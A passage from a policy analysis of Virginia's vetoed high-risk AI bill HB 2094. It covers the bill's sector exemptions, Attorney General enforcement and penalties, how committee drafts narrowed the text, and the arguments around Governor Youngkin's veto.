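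| Insurers, and high-risk systems that they deploy, or that they or others develop for them, for the business of insurance | The State Corporation Commission or a comparable federal body supervises the insurer and can examine it under existing laws on unfair trade practices and discrimination, or under AI guidance or regulations that help prevent algorithmic discrimination |
| Telehealth companies | They provide or facilitate telehealth services |
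| Health care bodies covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | They provide AI recommendations that need a health care provider's action to take effect, or services that use AI for administration, quality measurement, security, or internal cost or performance improvement |
| Federally approved systems | A federal agency, or an entity that the Federal Housing Finance Agency regulates, has approved, authorised, certified, cleared or developed the system; or the system meets their standards, and those are substantially equivalent to the bill's or stricter |
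| Systems acquired by or for the federal government | The system is not a high-risk one used in a decision about employment or housing |
| Systems in a sandbox (a supervised testing environment) | Active participants use the system only for pre-deployment work, a government entity oversees the sandbox, and the system complies with the bill |

The sandbox exemption is circular, since a system had to comply with the bill to escape it.

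The bank clause breaks off mid-sentence, after requiring guidance or regulations that apply to high-risk AI "and such guidance or regulations". The insurance clause uses almost the same words but goes on to require that the guidance "aid in the prevention and mitigation of algorithmic discrimination". The bank clause was also complete in the bill as introduced, with stricter conditions.

Williams Mullen's *Virginia's High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act Awaits Governor's Signature* (2025) quotes the bank clause, including the fragment, without comment. A court would probably have ignored the last five words, because it could hardly have invented a condition the legislature did not enact. If so, the guidance would not have needed to address discrimination.

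The health care clause is also loosely drafted. The conditions on AI use seem to apply only to HIPAA-covered entities, so a hospital that offers video appointments might have been exempt for everything it did. WilmerHale lists HIPAA-covered entities as exempt without mentioning their conditions. The bill would probably still have covered a clinic with no telehealth that let software alone decide who got a treatment, unless the clinic could present the decision as "administrative". The exemption for recommendations that need a clinician's action adds little, because such a system would seldom have been high-risk anyway.

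A system approved by a federal agency was exempt even if the agency had not checked it for discrimination. For example, the exemption covered a diagnostic tool that an agency had cleared only for safety. The requirement that federal standards be equivalent to the act's applied only to systems that met those standards without having been approved.

### Lending, insurance and health care

The bill treated decisions in nine areas as consequential, including financial services, insurance and health care, but it would have exempted many of the main providers in those three. In lending, it would mostly have applied to companies that are not banks, credit unions, savings institutions or mortgage lenders, and are not tied to one.

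The argument for these exemptions is that these sectors already have regulators. The Virginia Bankers Association's *2025 Banking Legislation Update* (2025) argued that anti-discrimination and risk management rules bind banks whether or not they use AI, and credited Maldonado with adding language to avoid extra burdens. In a letter to Youngkin, the association (2025) described the aim as avoiding "conflicting or additional obligations on an already heavily regulated industry". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) went further and asked for a veto, arguing that lawmakers should regulate AI only where existing laws fall short.

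The argument for exemption is strongest for insurance. The Virginia Bureau of Insurance's *Administrative Letter 2024-01* (2024) states that the state's unfair discrimination laws apply to insurers whatever technology they use. The Bureau expects every insurer to keep a written program for AI systems that "make or support" decisions, a broader standard than HB 2094's "principal basis". It strongly encourages testing for bias, and insurers can expect questions about their models during examinations. Its guidelines include telling affected consumers that AI is in use but not offering them an individual appeal, so an exempt insurer's customers would have lacked the appeal that the bill gave other consumers.

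The argument is weaker for banks, and events since the veto have weakened it further. In April 2026, federal regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on faulty models. The head of the American Bankers Association noted that regulators often evaluate banks' AI under this framework (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), but the agencies said that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI and applies to banks with over $30 billion in assets (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). It still covers conventional credit-scoring models.

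Even so, a large bank could have relied on this guidance for the exemption, because the bill required only that the guidance be published and apply to high-risk AI. The bank could also have argued that the exemption covered all its systems, including a generative one that the guidance leaves out, because the clause exempts the bank rather than the model. Smaller banks would have had to rely on something else, perhaps the general lending rules.

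Those rules have narrowed too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). HB 2094 would have taken effect three weeks earlier. The rule leaves the federal Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged, as KPMG (2026) notes, so mortgage applicants keep more protection than people seeking other credit, such as a car loan.

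Relying on existing regulators therefore means that protection can shrink when they change their policies. Removing the bank exemption would have only partly addressed this, because HB 2094 covered only "unlawful" impact and so would have left out any unintended bias in lending that no other law forbade. Removal would still have required banks to complete impact assessments and provide notices and reasons for their decisions.

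The health care exemption has the weakest justification. Consumer Reports saw no reason to exempt companies just because HIPAA covers them, since that law serves a different purpose. A hospital can keep a patient's records private and still use a biased model to allocate treatment. Consumer Reports also questioned the exemption for federal purchases. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to stop exempting entire entities.

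### Proving an exemption

A company that took "any action authorized by an exemption" in § 59.1-610 had to show that the action qualified. This wording fits the exemptions for activities such as fraud prevention and research better than the sector exemptions, which covered companies such as banks because of the kind of business they were. A court would probably still have required a bank to show that it qualified.

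Section 59.1-612 would have required courts to construe exemptions narrowly, which would have mattered most where the exemptions were loosely worded. The bank exemption covers "service providers" without limiting it to their work for banks, so a software vendor serving both banks and landlords might have claimed it for a tenant-screening product. A narrow reading would have limited the exemption to the vendor's work for banks. A court might also have applied the rule to find that a few video appointments did not exempt a whole hospital.

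### How the Attorney General would have investigated

Only the Attorney General could have enforced the bill. The Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) put the cost of enforcement at $425,475 a year for at least two assistant attorneys general and one senior paralegal or investigator, a small team to oversee every covered company doing business in Virginia.

The Attorney General's main enforcement tool was the civil investigative demand, which the office could issue with "reasonable cause" to believe that someone had violated or was violating the bill. Under the procedure, borrowed from antitrust law, a demand can compel sworn testimony, documents and written answers. The recipient gets at least 20 days to produce documents and can ask the Richmond circuit court to change or cancel the demand. An individual who refuses to comply commits a misdemeanor,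 punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in jail, or both. The Code of Virginia's *Investigative authority* (2021) already gives the office the same power under the state's consumer privacy law.

During an investigation, the Attorney General could also have required a developer's relevant documentation, or a deployer's relevant risk management policy, impact assessments and records. But companies would not have had to file any of these in advance, so the office would have needed a complaint or some other lead, and many consumers would not have known that software had made a decision about them.

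Before suing, the Attorney General would have to consult the company about whether the violation can be fixed. The final text of the bill allows the office to issue an investigative demand but does not require one, contrary to Greenberg Traurig's statement that the Attorney General had to issue a demand before enforcing the bill.

### Cure and self-reporting

If a cure was possible, the Attorney General could have given the company 45 days from receiving a notice of violation to make it. This was discretionary, and the office had to consider six factors:

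1. the number of violations
2. the company's size and complexity
3. the nature and extent of its business
4. the substantial likelihood of injury to the public
5. the safety of persons or property
6. whether human or technical error probably caused the violation

If the company failed to cure the violation in time, the Attorney General could proceed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill gave small businesses no explicit relief. The second factor comes closest to providing it.

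Consumer Reports wanted the cure provision deleted because attorneys general can already drop a case, and because a chance to cure gives companies a perverse incentive, presumably to wait until they are caught before complying. This objection is stronger against laws that guarantee a cure period. Under HB 2094, a company that waited would have risked the Attorney General not offering it a chance to cure.

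The bill also offered companies an affirmative defence, which they would have had to prove, for violations they discovered themselves through red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) or any "other method". Within 45 days, the company had to cure the violation, notify the Attorney General, and supply evidence that it had mitigated any harm. It also had to be complying with the rest of the bill, so one unrelated lapse could have defeated the defence.

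This gave companies a good reason to test their systems. The meaning of "discovers" is less clear, and a company might have argued that reading a newspaper report of its violation counted as a "method" of discovery.

### Penalties for 200 missing notices

The court could have ordered a company to stop a violation and imposed a civil penalty of up to $1,000, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if the violation was willful. The company would also have owed reasonable attorney fees, expenses and costs.

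Suppose a landlord uses a covered system to screen 200 applicants and gives none of them the required notice. The duty to notify applies because the application form feeds directly into the software. The penalty depends on the number of violations, but the bill's only guidance is that "each violation of this chapter shall constitute a separate violation", which does not settle how to count them.

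| How the court counts | Not willful | Willful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each missing notice is one violation | Up to $200,000 | $200,000 to $2 million |
| The whole failure is one violation | Up to $1,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 |

Counting each notice is the better reading, because the landlord owed a notice to each consumer. But $200,000 is only the maximum, and the bill sets no minimum for non-willful violations, so a court could have imposed far less.

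If the landlord noticed the mistake before the Attorney General did, it could have sent the notices late, reported itself and claimed the defence. It is uncertain whether the defence would have worked, because the notices were due by the time the software interacted with the applicants, and a late notice cannot restore an applicant's chance to apply elsewhere. The Attorney General would have faced the same question when deciding whether the violation could be cured.

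The penalties would have been lighter for developers than for deployers. A vendor that sold tenant-screening software to five landlords without the required documents would probably have committed five violations, even if the software had screened thousands of people. The maximum penalty would then have been $5,000, unless the violations were willful. An order to stop selling the software would have hurt the vendor much more.

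Penalties would have gone to the Literary Fund, a state fund for public schools, rather than to the applicants. The bill barred private suits, although EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America had asked senators to allow them. Applicants could still have brought claims under earlier laws, but an applicant whose only complaint was the missing AI notice would usually have had no such claim.

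## How the drafts were narrowed and what became of the bill

The broken-off bank exemption and the lack of provisions on training data both date from the five weeks after Delegate Maldonado introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, when committees replaced its whole text three times. The first House committee added several of the bill's toughest requirements. Most of these were gone by mid-February, but a few provisions ended up stricter than Maldonado had first proposed.

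### The route through the legislature

Maldonado had introduced an earlier attempt the year before, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), as the "Artificial Intelligence Developer Act". A House committee's replacement text of 5 February 2024 added "High-risk" to the start of the title, but the bill did not become law. According to Route Fifty's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025), the 2025 legislation added duties for distributors and integrators to those for developers and deployers.

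HB 2094 had little to spare at any stage, as the record in VPAP's *HB2094* (2025) shows. (VPAP is the Virginia Public Access Project, a non-profit that tracks state politics.)

| Date in 2025 | Stage | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January | House technology committee, with the first substitute | 12–10 |
| 31 January | House Appropriations Committee, with the second substitute | 12–10 |
| 4 February | House of Delegates | 51–47 |
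| 12 February | Senate technology committee, with the third substitute | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| 14 February | Senate finance committee | 9–4 |
| 19 February | Senate | 21–19 |
| 20 February | House, accepting the Senate's text | 52–46 |

On 3 February the House rejected the first substitute and adopted the second, with amendments from Maldonado. The rejection was probably a formality, since the House had to reject one full replacement text to adopt the other. As a result, the 27 January version, in several respects the strongest draft, never passed either chamber.

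### The texts compared

The enrolled bill (the final text sent to the governor) matches the Senate committee's draft of 12 February on every point in this table, so the two share a column. The table leaves out the House's second substitute, so either chamber could have made the changes that first appear in the last column.

| | Introduced, 7 January | House committee, 27 January | Senate draft, 12 February, and enrolled bill |
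| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Developers, deployers, integrators, distributors | Developers, deployers, integrators | Developers, deployers |
| Decisions on "cost or terms" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer's duty of care | None | Any known or foreseeable discrimination risk | Only risks from intended and contracted uses |
| Training data | Data governance measures and checks for bias | High-level summary of checks for bias | No express requirement |
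| Deployer's presumption of reasonable care | Comply with the section | Comply, and have third-party audits completed | Comply with the section |
| Deployer's size and costs | Count in judging its risk program | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Validity and reliability analysis | No | Yes | Yes |
| Web page with assessment results | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for sending the decision | None | Three business days | "Without undue delay" |
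| Reasons, correction and appeal | After every adverse decision | After every adverse decision | Only if the decision used data the consumer had not supplied directly |
| Guidance needed to exempt a bank | As strict as the bill, with regular audits | Any that applies to high-risk AI | Any that applies to high-risk AI |
| Explanation for withheld information | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Principal basis" test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

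A summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, gives some idea of what the House passed on 4 February. It mentions only developers and deployers, so the House may already have dropped integrators. It also describes a duty on developers to test for bias before release, which none of the texts in the table contains. The summary most likely presents a duty to describe tests as a duty to run them.

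### What legislators cut

Legislators removed the duty on distributors first. A distributor was a business, other than the developer, that made an AI system available in the market. The Virginia General Assembly's introduced text required distributors to withdraw, disable or recall a system immediately if they had reason to consider it non-compliant. An online software shop would have had to judge whether other companies' products met a discrimination law. No later version contains a recall duty for anyone.

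An integrator was a company that built someone else's AI system into its own software. Both January texts required it to tell the deployer whose system was inside the product and whether it had retrained the model. The 27 January text also required it to pass on the developer's documents. Removing integrators from the bill may have left a gap. A company that put a tenant-screening model into a property management program without substantially modifying the model might not have counted as a developer, so the landlord might never have received the documents needed for an impact assessment. A court could have closed the gap by treating the finished program as a new system that the company had developed.

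The first substitute deleted "cost or terms", so the bill no longer covered software that approved everyone but charged some people more. It also changed "employment" to "access to employment" and "health care services" to "access to health care services", which moved the bill away from how people are treated once they have a job or a doctor. However, it added marital status to the list.

Third-party audits appear only in the Virginia General Assembly's text of 27 January, as a condition of the presumption that a deployer had used reasonable care. An independent auditor from a list kept by the Attorney General had to have completed "bias and governance audits" of the system. The audits were optional, and a deployer without them would only have lost the presumption. But the developer had to hire the auditor, so a landlord using the system could have met all its own obligations and still lost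 the presumption because its vendor would not pay for the audits.

The audits were the only condition of the presumption that would have required an outsider to look for bias. But the text required only that the audits be completed, so a poor result would not have affected the presumption.

The public web page required in the earlier draft might have made more difference in practice. Deployers would have had to link to it in their notice to consumers, and it would have described the system's logic, main parameters and data and given the results of the latest impact assessment. The page could have given journalists and the Attorney General's office leads that the final text did not provide. It would also have given companies a reason to write their assessments as blandly as possible.

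The worst cut for individuals was to their rights after an adverse decision. Both January texts gave anyone who received such a decision the reasons for it, a chance to correct data and an appeal. The Senate draft took all three away from the applicant who was refused an apartment because of disability benefits, since the software's only data were the applicant's own answers. It also weakened human review on appeal, from "if technically feasible" to "if technically reasonable and practicable", which lets a company argue that review would be too expensive or inconvenient.

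An amendment left the bank exemption with a broken sentence. As introduced, the clause exempted a bank only if its regulator's guidance was at least as strict as the bill and required the bank to audit its AI for discrimination and mitigate any it found. The House committee deleted those conditions but left the words introducing them, "and such guidance or regulations". It also extended the exemption to mortgage lenders and savings institutions, and the Senate draft added service providers.

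Legislators had removed the words that required guidance to address discrimination, which supports the reading that it did not have to. The argument isn't conclusive, because the drafters may have meant to add a milder condition, such as the one in the insurance clause, and forgotten to.

### What they added or tightened

The bill as introduced gave deployers a duty of care but required only documents and labelling from developers. The House committee extended the duty to developers, covering any known or reasonably foreseeable risk. The Senate draft then limited the developers' duty to "intended and contracted uses".

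A change to the definition of "developer" was at least as important. Both January texts defined a developer as someone whose system was provided "to consumers". Read literally, that definition excludes vendors that sell only to landlords, banks or employers, which is how most such software is sold. The Senate draft changed the phrase to "deployers or consumers".

Several of the House committee's other additions lasted into the final text:

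- the analysis of a system's validity and reliability in each impact assessment;
- the more detailed notice to consumers;
- the duty to explain withheld information;
- the instruction to construe consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly;
- the clause preserving claims under older laws.

The January substitute would have let companies withhold "other confidential or proprietary information" without qualification. The Senate draft limited this to information that state or federal law protects.

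The introduced bill required a deployer's risk management program to be at least as stringent as a recognised framework, but also reasonable given the deployer's size and complexity, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of the program. The House committee removed both the minimum standard and the allowances, which made the bill looser in one respect and harsher in another. A small landlord would no longer have had to match the stringency of NIST's framework, but the bill would no longer have expressly allowed for its size.

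### What was there from the start

The "principal basis" test, which exempted a system if a person gave its output meaningful consideration, has the same wording in the introduced bill and the final text. So do the four excluded functions, such as "preparatory task". The loophole that consumer groups attacked most was therefore in the bill from the start and was not a late concession to industry, although somebody may have asked for it before Maldonado filed the bill. The only later change nearby looks like a mistake. The January texts describe a substantial factor as one that "is" the principal basis for a decision, but the Senate draft puzzlingly says "uses".

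The Senate draft of 12 February kept the test and the four functions, although Consumer Reports had objected to both in its letter to the committee the day before.

There is less evidence about who obtained the changes legislators did make. The Virginia Bankers Association credited Maldonado with adding language to spare banks extra burdens. This fits the weaker bank test but does not show who drafted it. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB2094* include a request from the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents the payments industry, to remove financial services from the list of consequential decisions. The association's examples were harmless uses of AI, such as sorting expenses for tax purposes. Legislators kept financial services on the list, but sorting expenses probably would not have counted as a consequential decision anyway, because it does not determine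 whether anyone gets a loan.

In the same comments, Stefan Padfield of the conservative National Center for Public Policy Research opposed the exception that let companies widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, calling it discrimination in the name of anti-discrimination. The exception stayed in every draft.

### The Chamber's case for a veto

On 27 January, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a House subcommittee not to pass the bill as drafted. It wanted more time to examine conflicts with existing Virginia law, and warned of a growing "patchwork" of state rules. It also argued that nobody had worked out where existing laws applied to AI and where they left gaps. On 19 February, a day before the legislature finished with the bill, it wrote to Governor Youngkin asking him to veto it. This letter added that nobody had properly analyzed how the bill's liability and impact assessment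 rules would affect smaller businesses.

The complaint about analysis is fair as far as the state's official estimate goes. The Department of Planning and Budget counted only the cost of three new staff for the Attorney General. It did not count businesses' compliance costs or any savings to people who avoided unlawful discrimination.

The argument from existing law is weaker. The bill covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and its last clause preserved claims under existing law, so a direct conflict is hard to see. The bill would mostly have added information, in the form of assessments, notices and reasons. Anti-discrimination laws do not generally give a rejected applicant these things, and without them the applicant may not know there are grounds to sue.

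Other opponents made a broader economic case. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* that only the largest technology companies could afford to comply. It also wrote to Youngkin that the bill built on the European Union's "failed regulatory model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). In *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared the bill with the EU law and concluded that the similarities were superficial and "hugely outweighed by differences".

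IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* quotes Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill but thought it might put too much of the work on deployers and too little on developers. Cappio still considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice.

### Youngkin's reasons

Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, the last day for a decision. The message, published as the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), makes four main points:

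1. The bill would cost Virginia jobs, investment and new technology, undoing progress that included helping to launch 10,000 startups.
2. Existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protect consumers.
3. A "rigid framework" cannot keep up with a fast-moving industry.
4. The burden would fall hardest on small firms without large legal departments.

The fourth point is the strongest, because the legislature had removed the only reference to a deployer's size from the rules on risk management. The third is only partly right. The bill tied its standards to the latest versions of outside frameworks, so the standards could have changed without new legislation, but changing the list of 19 excluded technologies would have required it.

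Youngkin also cited Executive Order 30 of 2024, which set AI standards for the state's executive branch and created a task force. The National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) explains that the order governs state agencies, which the bill exempted, and applies to private companies only when they supply those agencies. The order therefore did not cover a private landlord's screening software.

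Before the veto, Maldonado had answered the argument for relying on a task force, telling the Virginia Mercury that the task force was helpful but that rules should be in legislation because those "don't expire depending on who's in office". The Washington Examiner repeated the remarks on 20 March.

EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) described the bill as "almost meaningless in practice". EPIC's criticism implies that most companies could have avoided coverage by having someone properly consider the software's output. If so, most could have avoided the burden too, although a law that protects few people can still burden the companies it covers. Youngkin's economic forecast assumes much wider coverage than the bill probably had.

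The House sustained the veto on 2 April. An override requires two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, and the bill had never come close to that level of support.

### The $30 million estimate

Accounts of the veto often mention compliance costs of nearly $30 million. The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) includes the figure in its summary of Youngkin's message, but the message contains no cost estimate. The publication's other article attributes the figure to unnamed "industry analysts".

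The closest identifiable estimate is ten times larger. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress, wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that compliance could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million. The trade publication CIO Dive gives the same number and dates the coalition's analysis to February. Someone may have misplaced a decimal point, or the smaller figure may cover only developers, but neither explanation has been confirmed.

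The larger figure deserves some scepticism. It is about 17 per cent of the $1.71 billion that Kovacevich gives as the value of Virginia's whole AI sector, which seems high for a bill covering so few systems. Kovacevich also wrote that every model update would bring further costs, but the final text required new work only after a "significant update" or a substantial modification. Legislators were still rewriting the bill in February, so the analysis may not describe the version that reached the governor.

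Kovacevich proposed strengthening existing civil rights laws instead, which is close to the outright prohibition that consumer groups asked for. But the same article also says to "just enforce the laws already on the books", which would not strengthen them.

### After the veto

Maldonado later planned a narrower version for health care, where HB 2094's exemptions had been hardest to justify. Legislators deferred most of the 2026 session's AI bills to 2027.

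In September, a new governor, Abigail Spanberger, issued *Executive Order 22* (2026), which creates another task force, a rapid-response AI group supported by a policy planning unit. Its tone is very different from Youngkin's, and it refers to risks "being foisted on Virginians by AI technology companies". The change somewhat supports Maldonado's point about rules that depend on who is in office. An executive order still cannot give a refused tenant the reasons or the appeal that HB 2094 would have provided, so the legislature would have to create any such right. When members return to the deferred bills in 2027, they will also have an October 2026 report from JLARC, their audit commission.
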